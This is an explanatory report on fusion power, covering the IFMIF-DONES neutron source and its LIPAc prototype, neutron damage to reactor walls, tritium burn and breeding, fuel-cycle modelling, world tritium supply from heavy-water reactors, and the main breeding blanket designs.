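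The construction phase of IFMIF-DONES formally opened in March 2023, according to *DONES Programme collaboration takes shape* by Fusion for Energy, the European Union body that manages Europe's share of ITER. Auxiliary buildings were going up by early 2024, but the main building took longer. The project received its building permit from the town council on 16 June 2026 (IFMIF-DONES, 2026), and Nova Ciencia's *El Comité de Gobierno del IFMIF-Dones se reúne en Escúzar* (2026) reports that work on the main building began in August. In late September crews were still preparing the ground and expected to start on the structure about two months later, according to Granada es Noticia's *Arrancan en Escúzar las obras del edificio que albergará el acelerador* (2026).

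Spain is paying 55% of the cost of IFMIF-DONES. The European Union has committed 202 million euros, or around 25%, according to Fusion for Energy's *European Union to invest 202 million EUR to IFMIF-DONES*. That implies a total of about 800 million euros. Italy, Japan and Croatia cover most of the rest.

While the auxiliary buildings were under construction, Fusion for Energy thought the facility could be running by 2034. That schedule now looks tight, because in July 2026 the partners were still developing and buying the five refrigerated modules that will form the main part of the accelerator, according to IFMIF-DONES's *DONES, F4E and INFN Reinforce Collaboration on Accelerator Development* (2026).

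Even if the machine starts on time, the first samples with 20 to 30 dpa would come out in about 2036 or 2037 and would still need testing. A European timetable presented by Righi, of Euratom, puts DEMO's engineering design between 2030 and 2040. Designers would have to choose the wall material years before the test results arrived. A delay of three or four years at Escúzar would leave them with no high-dose data before the design was finished.

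### The prototype accelerator

Several accelerators reach much more than 40 MeV, but none has run a deuteron beam this intense continuously. Europe and Japan are therefore building LIPAc, a 36-metre prototype of the accelerator's low-energy section, in Rokkasho, Japan. Its target is a continuous 125-milliamp beam at 9 MeV.

*Accomplishment of High Duty Cycle Beam Commissioning of Linear IFMIF Prototype Accelerator*, by Akagi, De Franco and colleagues, describes the best result so far, from a campaign that ended in June 2024. LIPAc accelerated 119 milliamps to 5 MeV, but only in pulses of 3.5 milliseconds, one every 40 milliseconds. The beam was therefore on 8.75% of the time, up from 0.1% in 2019. The average power was 40 to 45 kilowatts, the highest of any operating accelerator section of its type, but IFMIF-DONES needs more than a hundred times that.

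The obstacle was a set of eight couplers, the parts that feed radio waves into the accelerator. Stray electrons bounced between their metal surfaces, knocking out more electrons and overheating the couplers. In 2022 one coupler began to leak, and the team found melted or deformed rubber seals in five of the eight. Better cooling let the tests continue, but the team had to keep the beam off at least 90% of the time. New couplers have metal joints instead of rubber seals. Four have run continuously at 190 kilowatts on a test bench, but not yet in the accelerator.

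The teams finished assembling LIPAc in spring 2026, including the superconducting section that will raise the beam's energy from 5 to 9 MeV. They expect to start cooling it in December and to have a beam by spring 2027, according to Fusion for Energy's *LIPAc gets ready to operate*. Tests should then continue for three years, so the full results may not arrive until 2030, when IFMIF-DONES should be well into construction.

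Even if LIPAc meets its goal, it will not prove the whole concept, because its beam reaches less than a quarter of the final energy and it has no lithium target. A separate loop at Oarai in Japan has tested the lithium flow, but without a beam. IFMIF-DONES will be the first machine to combine a beam with flowing lithium at full power.

### Other proposed sources

American researchers have proposed a Fusion Prototypic Neutron Source, which could make neutrons with an accelerator or by some other method. Requirements from 2018 specified 8 to 11 dpa a year, with helium in the fusion ratio, in at least 50 cubic centimetres. That is about the same damage rate as IFMIF-DONES, but in a much smaller space. The aim was to get data on a few materials sooner and more cheaply than a full IFMIF could.

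A plasma could also serve as the neutron source. A tokamak built for this purpose could use more power than it makes, so its operators could inject fast deuterium into a tritium plasma. Kurtz and colleagues describe two American designs for a Fusion Nuclear Science Facility, with fusion powers of 76 and 125 megawatts. Both would deliver one megawatt of neutron power per square metre, or about 10 dpa per full-power year.

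Such a machine could irradiate whole components, including their welds, while exposing them to coolant, magnetic fields and mechanical stress, whereas an accelerator can irradiate only small samples. Several of these conditions may do more harm together than separately, and UKAEA considers the worldwide lack of facilities for such combined tests a major gap. European engineers have studied a similar tokamak, mainly for testing blankets, and a Danish start-up, DANTE Fusion, is developing one as a neutron source.

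A plasma source, though, brings back part of the circular problem, because its own wall has to survive the neutrons and it needs tritium as fuel. At 125 megawatts it would burn about 7 kilograms of tritium per full-power year, whereas IFMIF-DONES burns none.

### Should the first plant wait?

Some planners would build a first plant without waiting for high-dose results, and UKAEA leans this way in its roadmap. STEP, the British prototype plant planned for the early 2040s, would contain material samples for robots to remove for testing, and the results would provide part of the evidence for later plants. Zinkle argues that fission and fusion neutrons do equivalent damage for the same dpa. If so, decades of fission data already cover much of what the first wall will go through.

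In the plan for the Fusion Nuclear Science Facility, the vacuum vessel would sit behind the shielding and use proven materials, while everything inside it would be treated as experimental. Engineers would design the first blanket for 10 dpa and, if it held up, the next for 20 dpa and the one after that for 40. Kurtz and colleagues note that extrapolating by a factor of two is standard practice for fission reactors. A plant that took 4.5 dpa a year would need just over two years to reach the first limit, so its operators could inspect the wall well before the damage went beyond the range of existing data. The drawback is that the plant would have to shut down often to replace parts.

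But Zinkle's evidence for equivalence covers only displacement damage. On the same slide, Zinkle calls the effect of the extra helium and hydrogen a critical unanswered question, and later says that researchers need a source such as IFMIF. Extrapolation is also riskiest between 10 and 20 dpa, because Kurtz and colleagues expect helium embrittlement, swelling and creep to appear above 10 dpa. A blanket in good condition at 10 dpa might therefore not yet show the damage that would eventually make it fail. If the next blanket failed, engineers without separate test data would struggle to identify which effect was responsible.

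The models are too uncertain to show whether a wall would last its planned lifetime. At 12 appm of helium per dpa, Gilbert and colleagues' limits for iron's grain boundaries correspond to about 6 to 64 dpa, depending on grain size. That range includes the planned lifetimes of both the first European DEMO blanket and its successor.

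## Can a plant make its own tritium, and where would the first supply come from?

A fusion plant can make tritium using the same neutrons that damage its wall. Each D-T reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can turn a lithium nucleus into a new tritium nucleus. If the plant wastes too many neutrons, or loses too much tritium on the way back to the plasma, it runs out of fuel. It also needs an initial supply from outside, because breeding cannot start until the plasma burns.

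### How much tritium a plant burns

A gigawatt is 10⁹ joules per second. Each reaction releases 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules, so a gigawatt of fusion power takes about 3.55 × 10²⁰ reactions per second. A year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, and a tritium atom has a mass of 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. One gigawatt for one year therefore burns

3.55 × 10²⁰ × 3.16 × 10⁷ × 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ ≈ 56 kg

A fusion plant burns 55.6 kg of tritium per gigawatt of fusion power in a year of continuous operation, according to *Physics and Technology Conditions for Attaining Tritium Self-Sufficiency* (Sawan and Abdou, 2005). Articles about fusion sometimes give a figure near 160 kg, which is per gigawatt of electricity. A plant that sells 35% of its fusion power as electricity needs almost 2.9 gigawatts of fusion power to deliver one gigawatt to the grid, and 2.9 × 56 is about 160.

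Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of 12.3 years, so any stock loses about 5.5% a year. If ten kilograms were stored in 2026, about two would remain in 2055.

### Breeding tritium from lithium

Natural lithium is a mixture of two isotopes, about 7.5% lithium-6 and 92.5% lithium-7. Both can produce tritium:

neutron + lithium-6 → helium-4 + tritium + 4.8 MeV

neutron + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron − 2.5 MeV

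The lithium-6 reaction works with neutrons of any energy, but best with slow ones. It releases energy, which adds to the plant's heat. The lithium-7 reaction absorbs energy, so only fast neutrons can cause it, but it leaves a neutron free to react again.

The tritium breeding ratio (TBR) is the number of tritium atoms produced in the blanket for each one burned in the plasma. If lithium-6 absorbed every fusion neutron, the TBR would be exactly 1. In practice, steel absorbs some neutrons and others escape through gaps, so the ratio would fall below 1. To make up for these losses, designers usually add beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can emit two neutrons when a fast one strikes them.

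How much of this multiplier a blanket needs depends on the form of the lithium. Sawan and Abdou compared materials in an idealised, steel-free blanket two metres thick. Liquid lithium and a lithium-lead alloy bred the most tritium. Pure lithium can do without a separate multiplier because its lithium-7 returns neutrons, and the lead in the alloy acts as a multiplier. Ceramics such as lithium titanate bred poorly and would need a lot of added multiplier. The designers of *Yinsen*, the small tokamak for ships, calculate a TBR of about 1.1 with no dedicated multiplier, but their molten salt already contains beryllium.

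### How much breeding is enough

A plant is self-sufficient in tritium if its achievable TBR is at least as high as its required TBR. The required TBR is the lowest value at which the plant never runs short of tritium. The achievable TBR is what a given design can produce, according to a detailed three-dimensional calculation of where its neutrons go.

Several things push the required TBR above 1. Some tritium decays before the plant can burn it, and some leaks away or leaves in waste. Some is always held in pumps, pipes and processing equipment, or trapped in the walls. Operators also want a reserve to keep the plasma running when part of the processing system fails. For the industry to grow, each plant must also save enough tritium to start another. Engineers call the time this takes the doubling time.

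The achievable TBR falls as a design becomes more realistic. Heating systems, fuel injectors and instruments need ports through the blanket, and the divertor takes up more of the wall. If the ports and divertor receive 15% of the neutrons and nothing behind them breeds tritium, the blanket must produce an average of 1.29 tritium atoms for each neutron that reaches it to achieve an overall TBR of 1.1.

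Sawan and Abdou also found that structural material could reduce tritium breeding by up to 30% when it filled a fifth of the blanket, and that thickening the first wall to four centimetres could reduce breeding by up to 16%. Adding steel to the wall to address radiation damage therefore makes it harder to breed enough tritium.

Tokamak power-plant studies had calculated TBRs of about 1.15. Sawan and Abdou took this as a likely upper limit, because the designs were incomplete and the nuclear data were uncertain. They then modelled the fuel cycle and found that the required TBR would stay below this limit only if the plasma burned more than about 5% of its tritium on each pass, the reserve covered less than five days, and the doubling time exceeded four years. In a much worse case, with 0.5% burned per pass and a six-day reserve, the required TBR was 1.65.

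### Following tritium around the plant

Most injected tritium leaves the plasma unburned. Pumps remove it along with deuterium and helium, and a processing plant cleans the mixture, separates the hydrogen isotopes and sends them back to the injectors. A second, slower loop extracts new tritium from the blanket.

Engineers model both loops by treating each component as a tank. Delaporte-Mathurin, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed tritium fuel cycle modelling workflow for fusion reactors*, write the equation for the tritium in component i as

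dIᵢ/dt = Fᵢ − (1 + εᵢ) Iᵢ/τᵢ − λIᵢ + Sᵢ

Iᵢ is the mass of tritium in the component and Fᵢ is the total flow into it from other components. The residence time τᵢ is how long tritium typically stays there, so Iᵢ/τᵢ is the flow out to the next component. The term εᵢ adds losses such as leaks, λ is the decay constant (about 0.056 per year), and Sᵢ is any tritium made inside the component, as in the blanket.

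When the flows are steady and the losses small, the equation reduces to

tritium held = flow × residence time

A plant with 3 gigawatts of fusion power burns 168 kg of tritium per full-power year, or 0.46 kg a day. If 2% of the injected tritium fuses before the pumps remove it (a tritium burn efficiency of 2%), operators must inject 0.46/0.02 = 23 kg a day. If the exhaust takes four hours to process, the processing system holds 23 × 4/24, or almost 4 kg.

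At a burn efficiency of 5%, the same plasma needs 9.2 kg of tritium a day, and if processing takes one hour, the processing system holds less than 0.4 kg. The plant produces the same power with a tenth as much tritium in that system.

The start-up inventory is the tritium a plant must have before its own breeding can keep it running. Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues modelled a plant like ARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build after SPARC. In the model, all the tritium starts in storage. The store shrinks for about ten days as tritium fills the other components, then grows again once enough bred tritium arrives, so the first supply must be large enough to last until then.

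They also simulated a one-day failure of the equipment that extracts tritium from the blanket. With a single extraction column, tritium built up in the blanket while the store ran down. A second column in parallel prevented this, so spare equipment can partly replace a tritium reserve.

The tank equation assumes each component is well mixed, and its simplest form leaves out tritium trapped in metal. Neutron damage creates more traps, and earlier modelling that Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues cite suggests that these traps could seriously reduce the efficiency of the whole cycle.

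### Burn efficiency and availability

*Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle* (Abdou et al., 2021) applied a detailed model of this kind to power plants. For a 3-gigawatt plant, it calculated a start-up inventory of about 11 kg with a burn efficiency of 2% and four hours of processing, and less than 5 kg with 5% and one hour. Both values are well above the amounts in the worked example because tritium also has to fill the rest of the plant.

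The reserve can matter even more. Abdou and colleagues found that keeping enough tritium for 24 hours of operation would make the start-up inventory unacceptably large. In the 2% example, a day's supply is 23 kg, close to the world's civilian stock. They conclude that the processing equipment must be reliable enough, and quick enough to repair, that a reserve of a few hours will do.

Their most surprising result concerns availability:

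| Availability | Burn efficiency | Tritium self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| below 10% | any | impossible |
| above 30% | 1–2% | possible |
| above 50% | above 2% | achievable with reasonable confidence |

Availability matters so much because tritium decays whether or not the plant is running, but the blanket breeds it only while the plasma burns. As a rough calculation, suppose the 3-gigawatt plant holds 11 kg and wants to save another 11 kg for a second plant within five years. It would lose about 0.6 kg of its own tritium a year to decay and have to save 2.2 kg a year, so it would need to breed 2.8 kg a year more than it burns. A plant that ran all the time would burn 168 kg a year and need a TBR of about 1.02. At 10% availability it would burn only 16.8 kg a year and need a TBR of 1.17, which is above what Sawan and Abdou thought achievable. The calculation leaves out every loss except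 the decay of the plant's own 11 kg.

First plants may well run less than 50% of the time, because machines will have to do all the repairs inside the vessel. European planners assumed 30% for their DEMO, which is at the edge of the range where self-sufficiency is possible. *Yinsen* reports that American fission plants ran at 40 to 60% of capacity in the 1970s and 1980s and took decades to reach 90%.

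Burn efficiency is just as uncertain. It is the fuelling efficiency (the share of injected tritium that gets into the hot core) multiplied by the burn fraction (the share of that tritium that fuses). Operators would fuel the core with injected pellets of frozen hydrogen. Abdou and colleagues expect less than 25% of the pellet fuel in a DEMO to stay in the core, but stress that this extrapolation is very uncertain. At a fuelling efficiency of 25%, the plasma would have to burn 8% of the tritium that reached the core to achieve a burn efficiency of 2%.

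ITER's estimated burn fraction is about 0.36%, counting all the fuel used to feed the core, flush out helium and protect the divertor. ITER can tolerate this because it will buy its tritium instead of having to make its own. A 3-gigawatt plant with the same burn fraction would have to inject about 128 kg of tritium a day. If processing took four hours, the processing system would hold 21 kg at any time.

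The estimate assumes that all the injected fuel is half tritium. If operators put tritium only into the core pellets and used pure deuterium at the edge, the burn fraction would rise to between 1.8 and 3.6%, a range that spans the 2% threshold. No existing tokamak can reproduce the conditions, so nobody can check the models behind the estimate until ITER runs.

Abdou and colleagues concluded that the physics and technology available in 2021 would not let a DEMO breed enough tritium, obtain its first supply and handle its tritium safely. They presented the thresholds as targets for research, and several groups have since looked for ways to meet them.

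### Circulating less tritium

One option is to shorten the processing. In direct internal recycling, special pumps separate hydrogen from the rest of the exhaust and send much of it straight back to the injectors, skipping the isotope separation plant. Only the remainder takes the slow route. Meschini and Moscheni (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Plasma and Tritium Fuel Cycle*, give the average processing time as

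f × (time in the short loop) + (1 − f) × (time in the full processing plant)

where f is the fraction of the exhaust that takes the short loop. Full processing takes about two to five hours, while some pumps could complete the short loop in seconds. If 80% of the exhaust took the short route, a four-hour average would fall to about 50 minutes, and the tritium held in processing would shrink by almost 80%. The pumps have worked in laboratories, but no fusion machine has ever run such a loop.

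Another option is to put less tritium into the plasma. If the total amount of fuel stays the same, the fusion power is proportional to f_T × (1 − f_T), where f_T is the tritium fraction of the fuel. Power is highest at an even mixture, but a plasma with one third tritium still produces 89% of that maximum. It uses a third less tritium than the even mixture, so its burn efficiency is a third higher.

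In *Tritium-Lean Fusion Power Plants with Asymmetric Deuterium-Tritium Transport and Pumping*, Parisi, Meschini and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to raise burn efficiency much further without losing power. In one example, for a 481-megawatt ARC-like plant, burn efficiency rose from 2.6% to 29%, so operators had to inject only one-eleventh as much tritium.

The gain depends on two large assumptions. Deuterium would have to diffuse out of the plasma five times as fast as tritium, and the divertor pumps would have to remove tritium five times as readily as deuterium. Experiments and simulations do show differences between the isotopes, but Parisi and colleagues call the results on particle transport far from definitive and propose no mechanism for the fivefold difference. Some existing pumps remove deuterium more readily than tritium because it is lighter. Parisi and colleagues suggest reversing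 this by separating the isotopes near the divertor and putting deuterium back, or by spinning the exhaust in a plasma centrifuge. Their result shows how much a plant could gain if transport and pumping improved this way, but it is not an estimate of what a plant would achieve.

A smaller plant also needs less tritium. Abdou and colleagues found that the start-up inventory increases linearly with fusion power. Scaling down their 3-gigawatt results in proportion gives about 1.9 kg for a 525-megawatt plant at a burn efficiency of 2%, and less than 900 grams at 5% with one-hour processing. Estimates of hundreds of grams for ARC-like plants are therefore plausible under good conditions. But Abdou and colleagues also give about 1 kg for a facility of only 100 megawatts, so proportional scaling may underestimate what small plants need.

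### The gas at the edge of the plasma

Meschini and Moscheni found a problem that most fuel-cycle models had left out. Operators inject fuel into the core, but they also puff gas into the edge of the plasma to help cool it before it touches the divertor and to help the pumps remove helium. Very little of this gas reaches the core. Modellers had usually assumed that it contained no tritium and could be ignored.

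Meschini and Moscheni compiled gas-puffing data for 354 cases from 25 machines, including existing experiments and designs for future plants. They included only cases where the divertor plasma was cool enough to be relevant to a power plant. On average, the amount of fuel puffed in was about ten times the amount injected into the core. The ratio was about 2 in the lowest case and about 70 in the European DEMO. Many of the cases are simulations, and the puffing rates are accurate only to within a factor of two, but errors of that size would not reverse the result.

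Two of the remedies conflict. Abdou and colleagues proposed raising the burn fraction by using pure deuterium at the edge. But the short recycling loop does not separate deuterium from tritium, so it works well only if the exhaust has nearly the same mixture as the fuel. With pure deuterium at the edge, the loop would return deuterium-rich fuel to the core and fusion power would fall. Correcting the mixture before it reaches the core would take the extra processing that the loop is meant to avoid.

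If operators instead puffed an even mixture of deuterium and tritium, they would need to circulate much more tritium. Meschini and Moscheni modelled a 525-megawatt plant with a burn efficiency of 2%, an availability of 90% and a doubling time of two years. When 30% of the exhaust took the short loop, adding tritium to the puffed gas raised the start-up inventory from about 1 kg to about 4 kg, even at the low end of the expected puffing rates. The required TBR rose from 1.065 to 1.2.

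With 90% of the exhaust in the short loop, low puffing rates caused little trouble, but the highest rates doubled the start-up inventory and raised the required TBR to 1.14. So direct recycling might solve the problem if it worked almost perfectly, which nobody has shown at reactor scale.

There are compromises between the two extremes. With 10% tritium in the puffed gas and 90% of the exhaust in the short loop, fusion power settled at 48 to 86% of its full value, depending on how much gas operators puffed. With 25% tritium and little puffing, fusion power fell by only about 15%. Operators could also puff less fuel and cool the edge with more neon or another impurity, but some of the impurity would get into the core and dilute the fuel. The start-up estimates of a kilogram or less don't account for any of these drawbacks.

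### Tritium from heavy-water reactors

The first supply would almost certainly come from fission reactors. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, use heavy water, in which deuterium takes the place of ordinary hydrogen. The deuterium occasionally absorbs a neutron and becomes tritium. *Tritium supply and use* (Pearson, Antoniazzi and Nuttall, 2018) puts the output of a typical CANDU reactor at about 130 grams a year. A 3-gigawatt fusion plant would burn that much in less than seven hours.

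Operators in Canada and South Korea remove the tritium because it contaminates the water, and they store what they extract. Wheeler, of UKAEA, told Science|Business that the world's stock is perhaps 25 to 30 kg and that a gram costs $30,000 to $40,000. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Tritium* puts the civilian stock at about 25 kg in 2024. The United States also makes about 2 kg a year in a commercial power station in Tennessee, but reserves it for nuclear weapons.

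The stock grows slowly. Pearson and colleagues give average extraction rates of 1.93 kg a year in Canada and 0.78 kg in South Korea when all the reactors are running. For a stock of 27 kg, one year's balance is

| | kg |
|---|---|
| Extracted in Canada | +1.93 |
| Extracted in South Korea | +0.78 |
| Lost to decay | −1.48 |
| Sold for uses other than fusion | −0.10 |
| Change over the year | +1.13 |

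Decay offsets more than half of what the two countries extract. The loss grows with the stock, so at these rates the stock could never exceed about 48 kg. If South Korea stopped contributing, the annual gain would fall to about 0.35 kg.

Stored tritium can be difficult to extract and ship. Pearson and colleagues explain that Canada and South Korea keep it bound to titanium in containers of up to 52 grams, and that extracting it would probably require special facilities and temperatures of around 600 °C. In 2018, the package available for international shipments from Canada could carry only about 5 grams, so a kilogram would take about 200 shipments. ITER had commissioned a larger container.

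### ITER's share

ITER, which is due to start D-T operation in 2039, will be the largest customer by far. Estimates of its demand differ. Kovari, Coleman and colleagues obtained an unofficial figure of 12.3 kg over ITER's lifetime in *Tritium resources available for fusion reactors in the long term*. Pearson and colleagues use roughly 18 kg, including about 1.1 kg a year for twelve years of full D-T operation. Suppiah, of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, put the figure at around 10 kg in *Canadian and International Fusion Fuel Cycle Capabilities supporting Global Fusion Energy Developments* (2025). Buying 1.1 kg a year would use up the whole annual gain in the table above.

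ITER's purchases will reduce the tritium available to later plants by less than the amount bought. Coleman and Kovari, in *Global supply of tritium for fusion R&D from heavy water reactors*, calculate that if ITER began D-T operation in 2036 and used 12.3 kg, the stock in 2055 would be about 5.5 kg smaller, because much of that tritium would have decayed by then anyway. If ITER started five years later, the reduction would be about 7.3 kg.

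### What would be left for a DEMO

Three groups of forecasts estimate how much tritium would remain for the next generation of plants. All were made when ITER planned to start D-T operation in 2035 or 2036.

| Forecast | Suppliers | ITER's D-T start | Tritium left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovari and colleagues | Ontario only | 2036 | about 0 to 16 kg in 2055 |
| Coleman and Kovari | Canada, South Korea, Romania | 2036 | 0 to 27.7 kg in 2055 |
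| Pearson and colleagues | the same three countries | 2035 | 12.2 to 27.6 kg in 2054 |
| Pearson and colleagues, delayed case | the same three countries | 2040 | 7.6 to 22.0 kg in 2057 |

The delayed case is closest to ITER's present schedule. Its range is wide mainly because nobody knew whether South Korea would keep its reactors running or whether Romania would build an extraction plant. The lower figure also allows for purchases by private companies and for planned Chinese and South Korean machines.

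Coleman and Kovari's figure of zero comes from a scenario in which Canada refurbishes only one more reactor, while Pearson and colleagues assumed Canada would carry out its published programme. Later events favour the second assumption. Castillo, of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, told Science|Business that Canada had committed to refurbishing many of its CANDU reactors to run until the 2070s, and called this a game changer for tritium supply. Romania has signed a $200 million contract for a tritium extraction plant.

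Even so, Suppiah expects only about 30 to 40 kg to become available worldwide over the next three decades, and he expects the stock to shrink once ITER starts using it. Canada also hopes to build a new, larger CANDU model, but Suppiah expects this to help only in the second half of the century.

Whether the remainder is enough depends more on the plant than on the supply. Coleman and Kovari found published estimates of 1 to 20 kg to start a DEMO, and Pearson and colleagues cite a worst case of 50 kg. In the delayed case, 7.6 to 22 kg would remain. The lower amount could start one 3-gigawatt plant that needed less than 5 kg, but not one that needed 11 kg. The higher amount could start at least four plants that needed less than 5 kg each, or two that needed 11 kg each. Several countries want their own DEMO, and a country with tritium may prefer to keep it.

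A shortage would mostly affect the first few plants. If each plant could produce enough surplus tritium to start another within five years, one plant could grow into a fleet of 32 in 25 years without more tritium from fission reactors. If the surplus were too small for that, every new plant would compete for the CANDU supply.

### Starting with deuterium

A plant could in principle make its first tritium itself. About half of the fusion reactions between deuterium nuclei produce tritium directly. The other half produce helium-3 and a neutron, and the neutron can breed tritium in the blanket. Operators would start with deuterium alone or with a little tritium added, then raise the tritium fraction as more tritium accumulated.

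Kovari and colleagues calculated how long this would take in a plant that produces about 2,400 megawatts with an even mixture of deuterium and tritium. They assumed a burn efficiency of 2%, a TBR of 1.1 and an availability of 30%. The plant would normally need 3.9 kg of tritium to start. It would take 6.8 years to reach full power if it started with 61 grams, enough for a plasma with 1% tritium, and 3.8 years if it started with 830 grams, enough for 10%.

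During those years the plant would sell no electricity while its owners paid interest. Kovari and colleagues estimate that for a $30 billion plant at 5% interest, this would cost about $2 billion per kilogram of tritium saved. Buying a kilogram at $30,000 a gram would cost $30 million, less than one-sixtieth as much.

Pearson and colleagues are more favourable to the idea. They cite calculations in which a plant reaches an even mixture within months, and argue that operators would have to raise the power gradually anyway while testing a new plant. They also note that the comparison with the market price means little if nobody has enough tritium to sell.

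The disagreement comes largely from Kovari and colleagues' assumptions about availability and cost. At 90% availability, their 3.8 years would fall to a little over one. Interest on a $3 billion plant would be a tenth as high. A deuterium start therefore makes little sense for a large public DEMO that runs 30% of the time, as long as tritium can be bought, but it might suit a cheaper, more reliable plant built later.

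Operators would still want around 100 grams of outside tritium to test the isotope separation system. The blanket would also have to breed well from the start, because there would be almost no stock to cover a shortfall. Wheeler acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated a full-sized blanket.

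## How are breeding blankets built, and what has been tested?

Engineers have designed many breeding blankets, but no one has yet run one in a working tokamak. A blanket must breed tritium, carry away most of the plant's heat, and stop enough neutrons to help protect the magnets. It must do all this in only about half a metre, and a change that helps with one of these tasks often makes another harder.

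The sharpest conflict is between cooling and breeding. The designers of STEP, the British prototype plant, want to use solid lithium oxide as the breeder. In one layout, they would pack it into pins with coolant flowing past. According to UKAEA's *LIBRTI Conference on Breeder Blanket Technology* (2026), a collection of talk summaries, they could keep the oxide below 900 °C by adjusting the pins' size. But pin size also affects how much structural metal the blanket contains, and so how many neutrons are left for the lithium, as well as the number of parts that could fail.

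The choice of coolant also affects shielding. Gehrig lists helium as a poor neutron shield, so a helium-cooled blanket needs more shielding behind it. Water stops neutrons well, and engineers have long experience pumping it, but any tritium that leaks into it makes the water radioactive. Both coolants must run at high pressure, which requires strong pipes and therefore more metal.

### Ceramic pebbles and beryllium

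Many solid blankets would contain pebbles of lithium titanate or lithium silicate, typically about a millimetre across. Helium or water in separate channels removes the heat. Tritium forms inside the ceramic and diffuses to the surface of the pebbles, where a slow stream of helium containing a little hydrogen carries it away. This is the simplest and most mature way to extract tritium.

At the UKAEA conference, Korean and Chinese researchers reported testing the process on 274 grams of lithium titanate pebbles. They exposed the pebbles to a D-T neutron source for six hours and then heated them in stages. Tritium release increased up to 400 °C and had stopped after four hours at 800 °C. The pebbles released about 10¹² tritium atoms in total, roughly one for every thousand neutrons from the source. At 400 °C, almost 80% of the tritium came out as water vapour, which a plant would have to convert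 back into hydrogen gas before using it as fuel.

The beryllium that ceramic blankets need as a multiplier is toxic, and it swells under irradiation, especially above 600 °C. It also reacts with hot steam, giving off heat and hydrogen, and at high temperatures the reaction can run away. A burst pipe in a water-cooled blanket could therefore cause a serious accident. Cooling with helium instead of water avoids the steam, but air could still get in through a broken pipe.

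Beryllium also breeds a little tritium, less than 1% of the total according to Gehrig, and retains 40% of it at 600 °C. If beryllium bred 0.5% of the total, it would trap about a third of a kilogram of tritium per full-power year in a 3-gigawatt plant.

A compound of beryllium and titanium, Be₁₂Ti, may be a better choice than pure beryllium. It swelled and retained tritium much less in a test that reached 19.5 dpa and 2,740 appm of helium. Other tests found that it oxidised 6 to 20 times more slowly. But it contains less beryllium per cubic centimetre and absorbs more neutrons.

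### Liquid lead-lithium

In the second family, the breeder is a liquid alloy in which about one atom in six is lithium and the rest are lead. The lead multiplies neutrons, and because the alloy is liquid, radiation cannot damage its structure. The alloy melts at 235 °C and reacts much less violently with air and water than pure lithium. It breeds tritium well only if its lithium is enriched in lithium-6.

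One of Europe's reference designs for DEMO uses water to cool the alloy. In a dual-cooled design, helium cools the walls while the flowing alloy carries away the heat deposited inside it. In a self-cooled design, the alloy also cools the walls, which removes the helium pipes but requires the alloy to flow faster.

The alloy is difficult to move faster because it conducts electricity. When the liquid flows across a magnetic field, the field drives currents through it and pushes against them, creating drag that the pumps have to overcome. An insulating layer between the liquid and the steel reduces the currents, but it has to survive heat, corrosion and neutrons.

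At the same conference, the company Tokamak Energy presented an estimate that drag on pure liquid lithium in a dual-cooled blanket would cause a pressure loss of about 0.5 megapascals (five atmospheres), against a typical limit of 2 megapascals. That is encouraging, but this design's blanket sits only on the outer side of the plasma, where the field is a relatively weak 3 tesla. The estimate also relies on simplified flow calculations, and the company says it still needs a full three-dimensional analysis.

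### Molten salt

FLiBe is a molten mixture of lithium fluoride and beryllium fluoride. The beryllium in the salt multiplies neutrons, although some designs may need more. FLiBe conducts electricity poorly, so a magnetic field slows it much less than it slows a liquid metal. It is also a good neutron shield.

These properties allow a simple design, which Ferry, Woller and colleagues (2023) call a liquid immersion blanket. A tank of salt surrounds the plasma vessel, and the salt both breeds tritium and carries the heat away. The design has little steel to absorb neutrons, and operators can drain the tank before maintenance. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a blanket of this kind for ARC.

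The chemistry is harder. Lithium in the salt is bound to fluorine, and when a neutron destroys the lithium, the new tritium can bind to the fluorine instead. The product, tritium fluoride, corrodes metal. Adding beryllium metal makes the salt less corrosive. Adding hydrogen moves the tritium into another molecule:

TF + H₂ ⇌ HT + HF

Here TF is tritium fluoride, and HT is a hydrogen molecule with one tritium atom. HT leaves the salt easily and can go back into the fuel supply, but it can also escape through the walls. It splits into atoms on the hot metal, and the atoms diffuse through and recombine on the far side. A treatment that reduces corrosion may therefore increase tritium leakage.

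Engineers can't yet predict this leakage well. In *Tritium speciation and transport in molten FLiBe*, Lunn, Orr and colleagues (2026) reviewed the measurements and found that many had used ordinary hydrogen or deuterium instead of tritium. They also found that the equations in one of the few direct tritium studies don't match its own graph. For a layer of FLiBe 8.1 millimetres thick at 700 °C, the equations give a tritium flow about 16 times smaller than the graph does. They could not determine the cause.

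| | Ceramic pebbles | Lead-lithium | FLiBe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant | helium or water | water, helium or the alloy itself | the salt itself |
| Neutron multiplier | added beryllium | lead in the alloy | beryllium in the salt, perhaps with more added |
| Tritium extraction | helium purge gas | gas bubbles or a vacuum behind a thin metal wall | gas flow, often with added hydrogen |
| Breeding | good only with beryllium and little steel | good with enriched lithium | good, if there is enough beryllium |
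| Main weaknesses | beryllium, ageing of the ceramic | magnetic drag, corrosion | corrosion, tritium leakage, melting point of 460 °C |

### Getting tritium out of a liquid

A liquid blanket has to release its tritium outside the plasma vessel, before the liquid goes round again. One method is a bubble column, a tall tank in which the liquid flows down while gas bubbles rise through it. In lead-lithium, tritium dissolves as single atoms, which pair up into molecules as they enter a bubble. The flow of tritium into the bubbles is

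J = h (c − K√p)

where c is the concentration in the liquid and p is the pressure of tritium gas in the bubble. K describes how readily tritium dissolves, and h how quickly it crosses the thin layer of liquid around the bubble. Smaller bubbles help because they have more surface for the same volume of gas.

Delaporte-Mathurin and colleagues added such a column to their model of an ARC-like fuel cycle. With a column 3 metres high and half a metre wide, at 350 °C, the gas removed about 10% of the tritium on each pass. Three one-metre columns in a row removed about 9%, partly because the average pressure in them was higher. These are calculations for lead-lithium, although ARC would use FLiBe. The team could not reproduce the results of the paper their equations came from, but they matched the results of a later study that used the same equations.

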